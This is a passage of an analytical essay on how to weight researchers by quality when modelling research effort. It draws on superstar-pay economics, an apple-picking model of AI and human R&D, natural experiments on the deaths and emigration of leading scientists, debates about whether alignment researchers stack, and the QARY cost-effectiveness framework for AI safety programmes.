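Whether several ordinary researchers can replace an outstanding one in such a search depends on what makes that researcher outstanding. Ten ordinary researchers can fully replace someone who makes ten times as many attempts of ordinary quality. Someone whose individual attempts are better is harder to replace. If the quality of attempts follows an exponential distribution, it takes 4 ordinary attempts to match one by a researcher who is on average twice as good, 83 if the researcher is five times as good, and more than 12,000 if ten times as good. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, large differences take fewer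 attempts to match, because ordinary researchers sometimes get extremely lucky. At α = 2, the number needed is the square of the quality ratio, or 4, 25 and 100 for the same three cases.

The constant-elasticity mix also has a concrete meaning in the Pareto case. If everyone makes many attempts and aᵢ is the quality of person i's attempts, the team's best result is typically proportional to (a₁^α + a₂^α + … + aₙ^α)^(1/α). This is the mix with ρ = α, without the division by team size.

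In the Q-model of scientific careers, a physicist's personal factor Q multiplies the impact of every paper, so a higher Q means better attempts. If everyone publishes 28 papers, three median physicists would be enough to match the total citations of a physicist whose Q is three times the median, which is about the 99th percentile. Matching that physicist's best paper would take about 26 median physicists, according to an illustrative calculation with the model's published variances.

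### Scarce computing power and superstar pay

Adding researchers increases the number of attempts only if nothing else limits it. At the companies that train the most capable AI models, the limit is often computing power. In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho uses this limit to explain why pay in the field varies so much. By his rough estimates, a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year, most researchers at the leading companies earn around a million dollars, and a few superstars earn more than $30 million.

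The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in ability can produce differences in pay on this scale. This requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that customers can't make up for lower quality by buying more. A recording by the best singer costs hardly more to supply to a million listeners than to a thousand, and nobody regards two mediocre songs as a substitute for a good one. A slightly better singer can therefore take most of the market, whereas a slightly better plumber can't because he can only mend one sink at a time. Ho points out that American actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

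AI researchers meet both conditions, according to Epoch AI. A single improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users. And because experiments are scarce, it is hard for extra staff to replace research taste, which is knowing which experiments to run. Ho imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

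A small advantage in taste can be worth a lot of money under these conditions. Suppose that each of the ten experiments costs $10 million, that their values are exponentially distributed, and that only the best result matters. The expected value of the best result is 2.93 times the mean. A researcher who picks experiments that are 20 per cent better on average raises this to 3.51 times the original mean. Without that researcher, the company would have to run 18 or 19 experiments to do as well, at an extra cost of over $80 million.

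Ho's argument depends heavily on the assumption that very good researchers all get the same two insights. If each instead got two of the ten at random, a pair of them would have 3.6 different insights on average, more than the superstar's three. Researchers with similar training who read the same papers probably do have many of the same insights. A company or funder can reduce this overlap by hiring people with different backgrounds. Ho acknowledges that researchers are somewhat diverse and can coordinate what they work on.

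Research taste also helps only when similar ideas have related values, so that the results of past experiments help predict the result of the next one. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, observes that if the value of every possible idea is an independent random draw, better thinking about ideas doesn't help, and progress is limited only by the capacity to test them. Nobody could then choose experiments better than anyone else.

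The superstar argument suggests that pay is an unreliable measure of ability. If superstars earn a hundred times as much as other researchers because of Rosen's mechanism, they might be only twice as good. They may also earn more because they manage teams, know a competitor's secrets, or can help a company that believes it is in a race. In Shockley's data, pay varied much less than output, so judging researchers by their pay would understate the differences between them.

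Large gaps in pay don't prove that gaps in ability are small, though, because a market can also produce large pay gaps when a few people are far better than the rest. Adler (2005) writes in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how talent and success are related even in the arts. Rosen thought stars are more talented than their rivals, if only slightly. Adler has argued that stars can emerge among equally talented performers, because people enjoy following an artist they can discuss with others. Direct measurement would help, but Ho knows of no good way to quantify the quality of AI researchers. *TasteVal* (2026) attempts to measure one part of that quality, experimental taste, by comparing AI systems with human experts.

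### Ideas out of reach

Some researchers may be unable to find certain ideas at all, however long they look. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this situation with a tree. People can reach every apple on it, while AI agents can reach only the lowest fraction λ. Both find apples at a rate proportional to the number still hanging within their reach. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples, the share remaining is

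λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H).

The left-hand term covers the easy problems (the low apples), which both groups solve, and the right-hand term covers the hard ones (the high apples). Agents can solve the easy problems quickly and cheaply, but no amount of spending on agents will solve a hard one.

The same formula applies to two groups of human researchers. Suppose that ordinary researchers can reach 70 per cent of the ideas in a field, that outstanding ones can reach them all, and that both work at the same rate of 0.1 per researcher-year.

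| Years worked by one outstanding researcher | Ideas found | Ordinary researcher-years needed to find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 39% | 8 |
| 10 | 63% | 23 |
| 12 | 70% | 64 |
| 13 | 73% | no number is enough |

How many ordinary researchers it takes to replace an outstanding one depends on how many easy ideas are left in the field. One and a half are enough in a new field full of easy ideas, but even a hundred are not enough once ordinary researchers have found most of what they can reach. A field can therefore grow for years before it stalls, without any sign in that time that it lacks outstanding people.

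The model also implies an order of spending. When agents are cheaper per low apple, and enough of the apples are low, the money should go to agents until their marginal return falls to that of humans, which happens at

x_A = (1/r_A) ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)].

If λ is 0.7 and a dollar spent on agents finds low apples five times as fast as a dollar spent on humans, the agents should pick 89 per cent of the low apples before the humans start. All further money should then go to humans. For a field of human researchers, this favours hiring many less expensive researchers first, then moving the budget towards those who can do what the others can't. In practice a field needs both at once, because a deep discovery often opens up easier questions. Cunningham and Shetty leave this effect out of their basic model.

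Returns in the illustration diminish faster than logarithmic returns would. Extending the outstanding researcher's work from 10 to 20 years finds another 23 per cent of the ideas, from 20 to 40 years another 12 per cent, and from 40 to 80 years only 2 per cent. This happens because every idea within reach is equally easy to find in the model. If the ease of finding ideas varied smoothly over several orders of magnitude, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument about fields, returns would be roughly logarithmic again. The exponential decline is an assumption of the model, and real fields may not follow it.

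Cunningham and Shetty cite as evidence a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, a training method devised by people, cut the time by 21 per cent, while two changes contributed by AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. In spring 2026 Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could achieve as much on such problems as a professional could in somewhere between a week and a month, and noted that running an agent twice does not double the gain. Newer models can find harder improvements, so these figures go out of date quickly, but repeated runs would still not add up as long as some improvements were beyond the agents' ability.

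### Joint papers and patents

Records of joint work can be used to test how individual abilities combine. *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) uses data on 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated an index of each person's citation impact by following people as they changed co-authors. They then looked for the kind of average of team members' indices that best predicts the impact of the team's work.

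The best predictor of a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' indices, so a team's impact depends more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones. Teams did substantially better than people working alone, but this advantage was smaller when the members' indices were further apart. In every field of science and patenting, people tended to work with others of similar impact, as Kremer's model predicts.

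The harmonic mean of 10 and 1 is 1.8. Leaving aside the general advantage of teamwork, a paper by an outstanding researcher and an ordinary one would therefore have much less impact than the 5.5 that a simple average gives. This is a problem for quality-weighted effort, which is the same however the researchers are paired. Imagine a field of ten researchers with an index of 10 and ten with an index of 1, all working in pairs. If each researcher works with someone of the same index, the ten pairs have a total impact of 55. If every pair is mixed, the total is 18.

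Pairing an outstanding researcher with a weaker one probably lowers a paper's impact by less than citation records suggest. Outstanding researchers may save their best ideas for their strongest collaborators, and give students or less able colleagues safer projects that would have had a modest impact whoever did them. Citation records can't easily separate this choice of projects from the effect of the weaker partner. Only an experiment that assigned partners at random could do so cleanly.

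The result also applies only to work that several people do together, not to a whole field. A field consists of many teams, and their results may add up even if each team is only as good as its weaker members. In that case, ordinary researchers could be poor substitutes inside an outstanding group and still be valuable in groups of their own. But the field may instead depend mainly on its best team.

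### Whether alignment researchers stack

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's experience, each new person with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction. He gave the examples of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programmes do little to speed each other up. Assistants and other support might make one such person twice as fast. Soares had also tried and failed to get several such people to work on one direction together.

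He illustrated the worry with a deliberately crude model. If every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. His second model allows some division of labour. Alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Forty people could finish the work in 25 years, and 4,000 could not finish any sooner. If only the total number of researcher-years mattered, 4,000 people would finish in three months.

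Several people who replied to Soares thought it was wrong to assume a fixed 30 years. Most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody knows which until someone has tried them, so more researchers raise the chance that at least one is pursuing a direction that works. If each independent direction has a 2 per cent chance of working, ten directions give an 18 per cent chance that at least one works, and a hundred give 87 per cent. Another reply was that if the time each approach needs is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years, the first of n independent approaches succeeds after 30/n years on average, which is as fast as if the researchers' efforts had added up perfectly.

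Exponential times are too optimistic, because they allow someone to succeed in the first week. A compromise is to assume that every approach takes at least 10 years, plus a random further time that averages 20. One researcher then takes 30 years on average, the first of four to succeed takes 15, and the first of twenty takes 11. Adding researchers helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, because no number of them can finish in under 10 years. Soares's concern is justified if the minimum is long compared with the time left before very capable AI arrives, and much weaker if the minimum is a year or two.

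How well researchers can combine their efforts also depends on the kind of work and how they organise it. Soares himself expects that many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel, but that work requiring new concepts is much harder to divide. One commenter argued that researchers worked independently because of the culture of the forums where much early alignment research appeared. Academic journals force researchers to build on earlier results, the commenter said, while forum users had more fun and gained more recognition by reinventing ideas in their own terms. Others pointed out that newcomers save time because their predecessors have already explored the obvious approaches. If these commenters are right, the tendency to work independently that Soares observed is partly a habit that the field could change.

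In a forum post about the prospects for alignment, Woods and Ace hope that one of the new researchers might be only a year away from a crucial insight. This is the simplest form of the search argument, and it is a reason to recruit widely even if most recruits achieve little. A commenter doubted that a field's progress follows the number of people in it. Both can be right, because each extra person can help a search on average even if years pass without a better result.

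A participant in the discussion of Taylor's estimate raised a different problem. A researcher 100 times better than anyone else in the field might still have no chance of solving alignment alone, while a whole organisation built around such people might succeed. A hundredfold increase in quality-adjusted effort is just under seven doublings, and the participant doubted that this would be enough in a logarithmic model that starts from a very low chance of success. The same amount of talent could do much better if it were organised in the right way.

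In the models considered so far, if each doubling of effort reduces the risk by 5 to 10 per cent in relative terms, a hundredfold increase, or about seven doublings, removes between 29 and 50 per cent of it. The result is the same whether the extra effort comes from a hundred people who understand each other's work or from a hundred who never speak. A model that ignores this difference will be roughly right about work that divides easily, such as testing existing systems, but could be badly wrong about work that needs several outstanding people to agree on a direction.

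## What happens when leading scientists die, leave or arrive

Productive scientists tend to choose productive collaborators, so economists can't tell from a joint record how much each scientist's output depends on the other. Deaths, political purges and mass emigration change who works with whom for reasons that have little to do with anyone's research. Economists treat these events as natural experiments, comparing the affected scientists with similar ones elsewhere.

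Collaborators and students produce less without a leading scientist, so a quality weight based only on the leader's own papers is too low. But rivals and newcomers sometimes produce more without the leader, in which case the weight is too high.

### Co-authors after a sudden death

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They came from a group of 10,349 scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, with exceptional funding, citations, patents or honours. The 112 had 5,267 co-authors on medical school faculties, an average of 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly every co-author with a control scientist of similar career age and past output whose eminent collaborator was still alive.

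After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the controls, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Part of the fall came from the end of joint papers with the star, but the co-authors' output without the star also fell, by about 5 per cent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned random dates of death to the controls' collaborators and found no effect.

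The evidence counts against two of three possible explanations for why co-authors' output fell after they lost the star. The first is that they had lost a partner in their current projects. The average pair had not published together for nine years, and close collaborators' output did not fall significantly more than that of casual ones. The second is that they had lost the money and contacts the star brought them. Co-authors' output fell no more when the star had ties to the panels that award federal medical grants, and the output of the star's former students fell no more than that of other co-authors.

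The evidence best fits the explanation that the star had been a source of ideas. The quarter of co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's lost about a tenth more of their output than the rest, while working at the same institution made no difference. Weaker evidence suggests that losses were also larger when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was merely well funded. The study can't rule out that stars helped their co-authors with journal editors. It also measures only what co-authors lost after the death, not what they had already learned from the star and kept.

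An illustrative calculation shows what this could mean for a quality weight. The stars had published about 140 papers each, or five a year if their careers lasted 28 years. Their co-authors had published 88 papers each in 24 years, or 3.7 a year. If each of the 47 co-authors lost 5.3 per cent of that, the total loss was about nine papers a year. Losing the star therefore reduced output by about 14 papers a year, only five of which would have carried the star's name. On these figures, the star's weight should be 2.8 times a weight based on those five papers alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the co-authors' losses allows a multiplier anywhere between 1.2 and 4.3.

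This multiplier is useful for deciding whether to hire or keep the star, but not for adding up a field's total effort, because the nine papers are already in the co-authors' own records. The star and the 47 co-authors together publish 179 papers a year. Giving the star a weight of 14 without lowering anyone else's would count those nine papers twice and raise the total to 188.

### Outsiders who move in

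A field can replace some of what the co-authors lose. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after a long illness. They took the papers each scientist published in the five years before death as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, they used a matching algorithm from the medical database PubMed to collect other papers on the same topic.

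This gave them 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The central papers in the two groups of subfields came from the same journals and years, had similar numbers of citations, and had last authors of similar age.

In the table, the right-hand column multiplies the published figures in the other two. None of the figures includes the star's own papers.

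| Authors | Share of papers before the death | Change in their papers | Effect on the subfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former co-authors of the star | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| Total | 100% | | +5.4% |

Azoulay and colleagues also estimated the total change directly, at 5.2 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The co-authors' losses here are much larger than the 5 to 8 per cent in *Superstar Extinction*, which covered everything they published. Some co-authors presumably moved to other topics.

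The extra papers came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas from other areas and mostly did not build on the star's work. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, while papers with few citations became slightly rarer, if anything. A count of papers therefore understates what the newcomers added.

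Stars don't seem to have deliberately kept outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on federal grant panels and only three edited journals. But newcomers arrived mostly after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist itself deters outsiders. Entry also appeared weaker where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group, or where the star's collaborators helped to award grants. These comparisons between subfields show only correlations, and many differences are not statistically significant.

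Suppose a star writes five of the 100 papers that a subfield produces each year. If the star's death raises everyone else's output by 5.2 per cent, the others write 99.9 papers a year instead of 95, so the star's net contribution to the subfield's output is close to zero.

Science as a whole does lose papers when a leading scientist dies. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers to the subfield did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced others that they would have written elsewhere. The same person could therefore add 14 papers a year to science but almost none to one subfield. The net loss to alignment depends on where the replacements come from, because researchers from ordinary machine learning add to alignment work while those who only switch alignment topics don't.

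The low net weight applies at most to the end of a star's career. Subfields gained most when the star's work there had been losing momentum, and the study doesn't measure the years when the star built the subfield. It would be a mistake to give the same low weight to a researcher whose best ideas are still attracting people.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most professors were civil servants, and within two years German universities lost 18 per cent of their mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none.

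In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used this difference to measure how much students depend on their teachers. The data cover everyone who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured each department's quality by the citations to its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. The dismissals lowered average quality in many of the affected departments because the people dismissed were often better than those who stayed.

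A rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality made students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations per student, compared with an average of about 11. The chance of receiving any citations at all rose by 16 points, which suggests that a few famous students don't explain the increase.

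Waldinger compared each department with itself over time, so permanent advantages of places like Göttingen don't affect the estimates. The dismissals also left more students per professor, an effect Waldinger estimated separately. But the estimates don't separate good teaching from an eminent professor's contacts and recommendations. Students would benefit from either, but contacts may only help one student get a post that another would have filled. The estimates also concern the average quality of a department, not the influence of any single professor.

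The professors who remained seem to have lost less output. In a 2012 study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians, Waldinger found no evidence that losing excellent colleagues in the same department made them less productive. This is consistent with the American result that co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and it suggests that sharing ideas or training matters more than working in the same place.

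*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the loss of scientists through dismissal with the loss of buildings through wartime bombing. It found that losing 10 per cent of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect later disappeared. The dismissal of star scientists reduced output much more than an average dismissal.

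*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, a study of more recent fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, qualifies the result for buildings. It finds that scientists recover quickly if they lose only generic equipment, but produce less for a long time if they lose equipment and materials they had built up for a particular purpose. Some of what looks like a scientist's personal productivity may therefore depend on things that wouldn't move with them to a new field.

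### Mathematicians and chemists who emigrated

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of the main study. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different areas, so the newcomers competed directly with some Americans and hardly at all with others.

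In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive. These Americans were more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstandingly successful paper. The Americans already in the field published less in total, and the Soviets' papers made up the difference. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

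If a newcomer writes ten papers a year and others write ten fewer as a result, the newcomer's net weight is zero, however good the ten papers are. But these results may reflect limits on jobs and journal space more than any limit on ideas. Universities have a limited number of posts, and a displaced mathematician who leaves research produces nothing that a database of papers can record. The study can't show what would have happened if American universities had created a new post for every arrival.

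In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind in the Soviet Union. They found strong competition between people who worked on similar topics, but positive spillovers when high-quality researchers worked directly with others. The American life sciences show a similar contrast between the losses of a star's co-authors and the gains of outsiders.

A 2014 study by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared the areas of chemistry in which Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany had worked with the areas of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the refugees' areas, mainly because the refugees attracted new people to those areas rather than making existing inventors more productive.

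The two migrations suggest that crowding out depends on whether a field can grow. The number of patents isn't fixed, and chemical companies could hire more inventors when an area became promising. Mathematics departments in the 1990s had less room to hire. The comparison isn't exact, because one study counts patents and the other counts papers from sixty years later. But it still gives funders a reason to add places when outstanding people arrive, instead of letting them compete for the existing ones.

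### The Ortega hypothesis

Leading scientists may also depend on everyone else. In 1930 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people. The Ortega hypothesis is the claim that great discoveries require the work of many ordinary scientists. If it is true, weighting researchers by their own citations undervalues the ordinary ones.

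The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the hypothesis in 1972 by examining which work physicists cited. Even minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Coles concluded that a small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on, and suggested that science might advance as fast with fewer people. Azoulay and colleagues cite them for the view that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published research.

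Lutz Bornmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2010 using a much larger dataset from the life, health, physical and social sciences. Highly cited papers referred to other highly cited papers more often than less cited papers did. This supports the rival "Newton hypothesis", named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

Both tests assume that a reference list shows what a paper depends on. Critics of citation analysis, including Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, have argued that authors leave out much of the work that influenced them. Authors are especially likely to omit routine measurements, standard materials and failed experiments. They also add references they did not need. If they copy many of these from other bibliographies, as Simkin argues, famous papers will collect references from people who never used them.

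Even an accurate reference list would show only how many sources come from eminent scientists, not how necessary each one is. A discovery might draw on 29 famous papers and one obscure measurement. The famous papers would make up 97 per cent of the references, but the discovery may be impossible without the measurement. A better test would be how easily someone else could have supplied the measurement. If any of a hundred laboratories could have taken it, the field needs some ordinary researchers but not all of them.

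The natural experiments can't settle the question either, because none of them removed many ordinary scientists while leaving the stars in place. Waldinger found that losing stars did the most damage, which shows that stars matter more per person, but ordinary scientists could still matter a great deal in total.

The research on outsiders suggests a different reason to keep a large workforce, which is that somebody has to be able to take over when a star dies. Azoulay and colleagues point out that today's journeymen may later become stars. The Coles' proposal to have fewer scientists would work only if selectors could tell in advance which scientists would never be needed. They can do this to some extent, but early records are noisy, so a smaller intake would exclude some future leaders.

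Citation-based weights are probably too low for ordinary researchers who supply data, software and replications, and roughly right for those whose papers nobody uses. A modeller who gives everyone below the top tenth a weight of zero assumes a much stronger form of the Newton hypothesis than the evidence supports.

### From mature fields to alignment

In the life sciences, the United States alone had more than 200,000 medical school faculty in 2015. The stars in the 2019 study had received an average of $16.6 million in federal grants, and their subfields had established questions that an outsider could take up. In alignment, a leader may be the main reason an approach exists. If one of the research leaders Soares described left, there might be nobody ready to continue the work and no outsider who wanted to.

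Azoulay and colleagues warn that gatekeeping may help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results. The prospect of controlling a field may also encourage people to take the risk of founding one. A discount for deterring rivals therefore makes less sense for someone establishing a direction than for someone who has dominated one for decades.

On the other hand, machine learning is a much larger neighbouring field, and its researchers already have many of the skills alignment needs. If some of them stay away because a few people seem to dominate alignment, the field is losing effort that can't be measured by counting its current members. Funders could reduce this loss without anyone leaving, for example by giving grants to newcomers who reject the leading approaches.

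Outsiders may find it harder to enter work that requires access to the most capable models. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over when research needs expensive, specialised equipment, though they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. If the same pattern holds in alignment, outsiders would take over more often in theoretical work, or in experiments on public models, than in work on a company's unreleased systems.

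In the American studies, the co-authors' losses took three or four years to become clear, and the outsiders took about five years to make up for them. An effect that grows steadily to its full size over five years averages only 30 per cent of that size over the first three. Students take even longer to contribute enough to make up for the time their teachers spend on them. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years should therefore give less weight to these indirect effects and more to a researcher's direct work.

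The effect of losing a leading researcher is harder to measure when they move to another AI company than when they die suddenly, because moves are much less random. People leave when a project is failing, or because a rival offers more computing power, and they often take colleagues with them. A drop in their old team's output could be the reason they left. A useful study would need to compare teams whose leaders left for reasons unrelated to the research, such as illness or a refused visa, with similar teams whose leaders stayed. It would also need a record of work that companies often keep private.

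## Ways of assigning quality weights to researchers

Natural experiments can show how valuable a scientist was to others, but only after that scientist has gone. An effort model needs a weight for everyone in the field, including people still working. Modellers have tried to get these weights from pay, expert judgement, publication records and employers' valuations.

A constant factor drops out of the logarithmic formula, so a method can put every weight too high by the same proportion and do no harm. But it has to get the ratios right, both between people and between years. Four invented researchers are difficult for any method:

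- A brilliant researcher spends five years on an approach that turns out not to work.
- An engineer publishes nothing, but builds tools that make ten colleagues 20 per cent faster, which adds as much as two more researchers would.
- A mentor writes few papers but trains people who become good researchers.
- A capable researcher does work that speeds up dangerous AI more than it helps alignment.

### Pay

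Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research effort over several decades by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker:

effective number of researchers = research spending / skilled wage

The wage is the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If that is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $1 million on salaries has ten effective researchers, whether it employs ten people on $100,000 or five on $200,000. Each person's weight is their pay divided by that average. By this measure, the research effort behind Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) has risen 18-fold since 1971, while chips improved at a steady rate.

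The method assumes that less talented researchers earn less. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues argue that if employers hire the best people first, later recruits are paid less and so automatically get a lower weight. This is one of their reasons for not correcting separately for diminishing returns to adding researchers.

But researchers' pay relative to other graduates reveals a fall in their ability only if it falls more than other graduates' ability. Ekerdt and Wu found that both groups became less able as college expanded. If ability halves in both groups and pay falls in proportion, researchers' relative pay stays the same, so each still counts as one effective researcher while achieving half as much. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that wider college attendance may distort their wage series, but they get similar results when they divide by GDP per person instead.

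Research spending also buys things other than researchers' time. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use a national series that includes spending on software, books, music and films. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, questions whether such spending is the best measure of research input. In alignment, the problem is spending on computing power. Suppose a hypothetical team of 20 people spends $10 million on salaries and $40 million on computing. Dividing its total spending by a wage of $100,000 gives 500 effective researchers. That could be a fair measure of the team's resources, but it doesn't measure how good its people are.

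Salaries alone can mislead, because pay understated the differences between researchers in Shockley's data and exaggerates them in a superstar market. Fortune (2025) described rumours that OpenAI paid top researchers over $10 million a year, and reports that it had offered bonuses of more than $2 million to stop people leaving for a rival. Google DeepMind reportedly kept some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months, on full pay. Measured against a skilled wage of $100,000, someone paid $10 million counts as 100 people, even in a year when they do no research. If someone leaves a $1 million job to do the same work at a non-profit for $150,000, their quality weight falls by 85 per cent, though they are no less able.

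Weighting by pay gives the researcher on a dead end a sensible weight, because the field did spend those five years. The engineer gets a fair weight if the employer notices the effect on colleagues and has to compete to keep the engineer. The mentor probably gets too little weight, since much of the benefit goes to the students' later employers. The harmful researcher may get the highest weight of the four, because companies pay well for work that speeds up their products.

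### Multipliers set by experts

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned models to compare programmes that bring people into alignment research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning and at peak productivity. The scientist must work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Multipliers adjust for any departure from this standard:

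| Factor | Examples of values |
|---|---|
| Role | scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, doctoral student 0.1 |
| Ability, relative to the average machine learning researcher | 0.9 to 1.5 for students in the programmes |
| Relevance, relative to adversarial robustness | 0 for topics of little relevance, 10 for detecting hidden triggers in models |
| Productivity, relative to the person's peak | about 0.5 midway through a doctorate |
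| Time discount | 20 per cent for each year of delay |
| Chance of still working in AI | falls over a career |

Role and ability stay fixed for each person, while the other factors change over a period of 60 years:

QARYs per person = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying) dt

The benefit of a programme is the total QARYs with it minus the total without it. In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and working until year 60. With every other factor set to 1, each student is expected to produce 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme, they would all work on irrelevant topics and produce none. The programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

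The other factors change such results enormously. These are the estimates for a real programme that gave undergraduates $50,000 in research stipends:

| Adjustments included | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
| Also role and career prospects | 130 | 2,600 |
| Also ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Also productivity, staying in AI and discounting | 17 | 340 |

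The students' ability is about average, so relevance causes nearly all of the rise from 130 to 900. Relevance is also the most disputed input, and according to the post, two plausible views of it could give estimates of a programme's final impact that differ by a factor of a thousand. Because relevance describes the topic rather than the researcher, a person's weight can change a hundredfold when they switch projects.

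The discount makes research eight years away worth a sixth as much as research today. The post's main justification is the fast early growth of research subfields, since work done when a subfield has three researchers can influence it far more than work done when it has 300. But Cotton-Barratt's formula already makes a unit of effort worth less as the stock of effort grows. If the stock grows by 25 per cent a year, the value of a unit falls by 20 per cent a year, which equals the discount in the QARY model. Using QARYs in a model with logarithmic returns therefore counts the same effect twice unless the discount is removed.

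Readers mainly questioned the post's baselines. In these, paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on hidden triggers for one year yields 84 QARYs, and paying a doctoral student $250,000 to do so for five years yields 8.7. One reader thought that one year of funding must be worth far less than 84 years of research. The modellers replied that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic of ten times the standard relevance, which makes 100, and that discounting and productivity reduce this to 84. For the student, they multiplied the same 100 by about 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for role, 5 for years and 0.5 for the discount. This gives 12.5, and they said more exact inputs would lower it. Another reader found that every ability setting in the published code was 1, and asked where the factor of ten came from.

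The replies explain the arithmetic, but the factor of ten for ability is hard to defend. If ability follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, about one researcher in 400 is ten times as good as the mean. If only 40 per cent of that variance is due to the person, the figure falls to about one in 26,000. A funder would also have to recognise such a researcher in advance. The modellers warn in a footnote that ability may seem to vary by several orders of magnitude once researchers have publication records, but that nobody can be nearly as confident beforehand.

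The role multipliers are crude. The engineer adds as much as two scientists but gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 2. A mentor gets a high weight as a professor but no credit for mentoring in any other job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, finds that research managers are especially scarce and notes that they multiply other people's impact without needing to be great researchers themselves. The researcher on a dead end gets a high weight if the experts judge the topic at the start, and zero if they revise their judgment after the failure. Harmful work would need a relevance below zero, but the lowest relevance in the post's examples is zero.

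### Publication records

The forum post that put the value of an extra safety researcher at $5 million a year comes with a calculator whose weights are based on publication data. The average researcher in the field has a weight of 1. A newcomer has a weight of 0.30 for the first two years, 0.70 for the next two and 0.80 after that. In the calculator, a student graduating in 2029 is assumed to have 3.6 working years before very capable AI arrives. This gives 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years, out of a field total of roughly 15,000. If each doubling of effort reduces the risk by 5 per cent, the newcomer removes about one part in 120,000 of it. The weights roughly halve this estimate, because the newcomer would otherwise count for the full 3.6 years.

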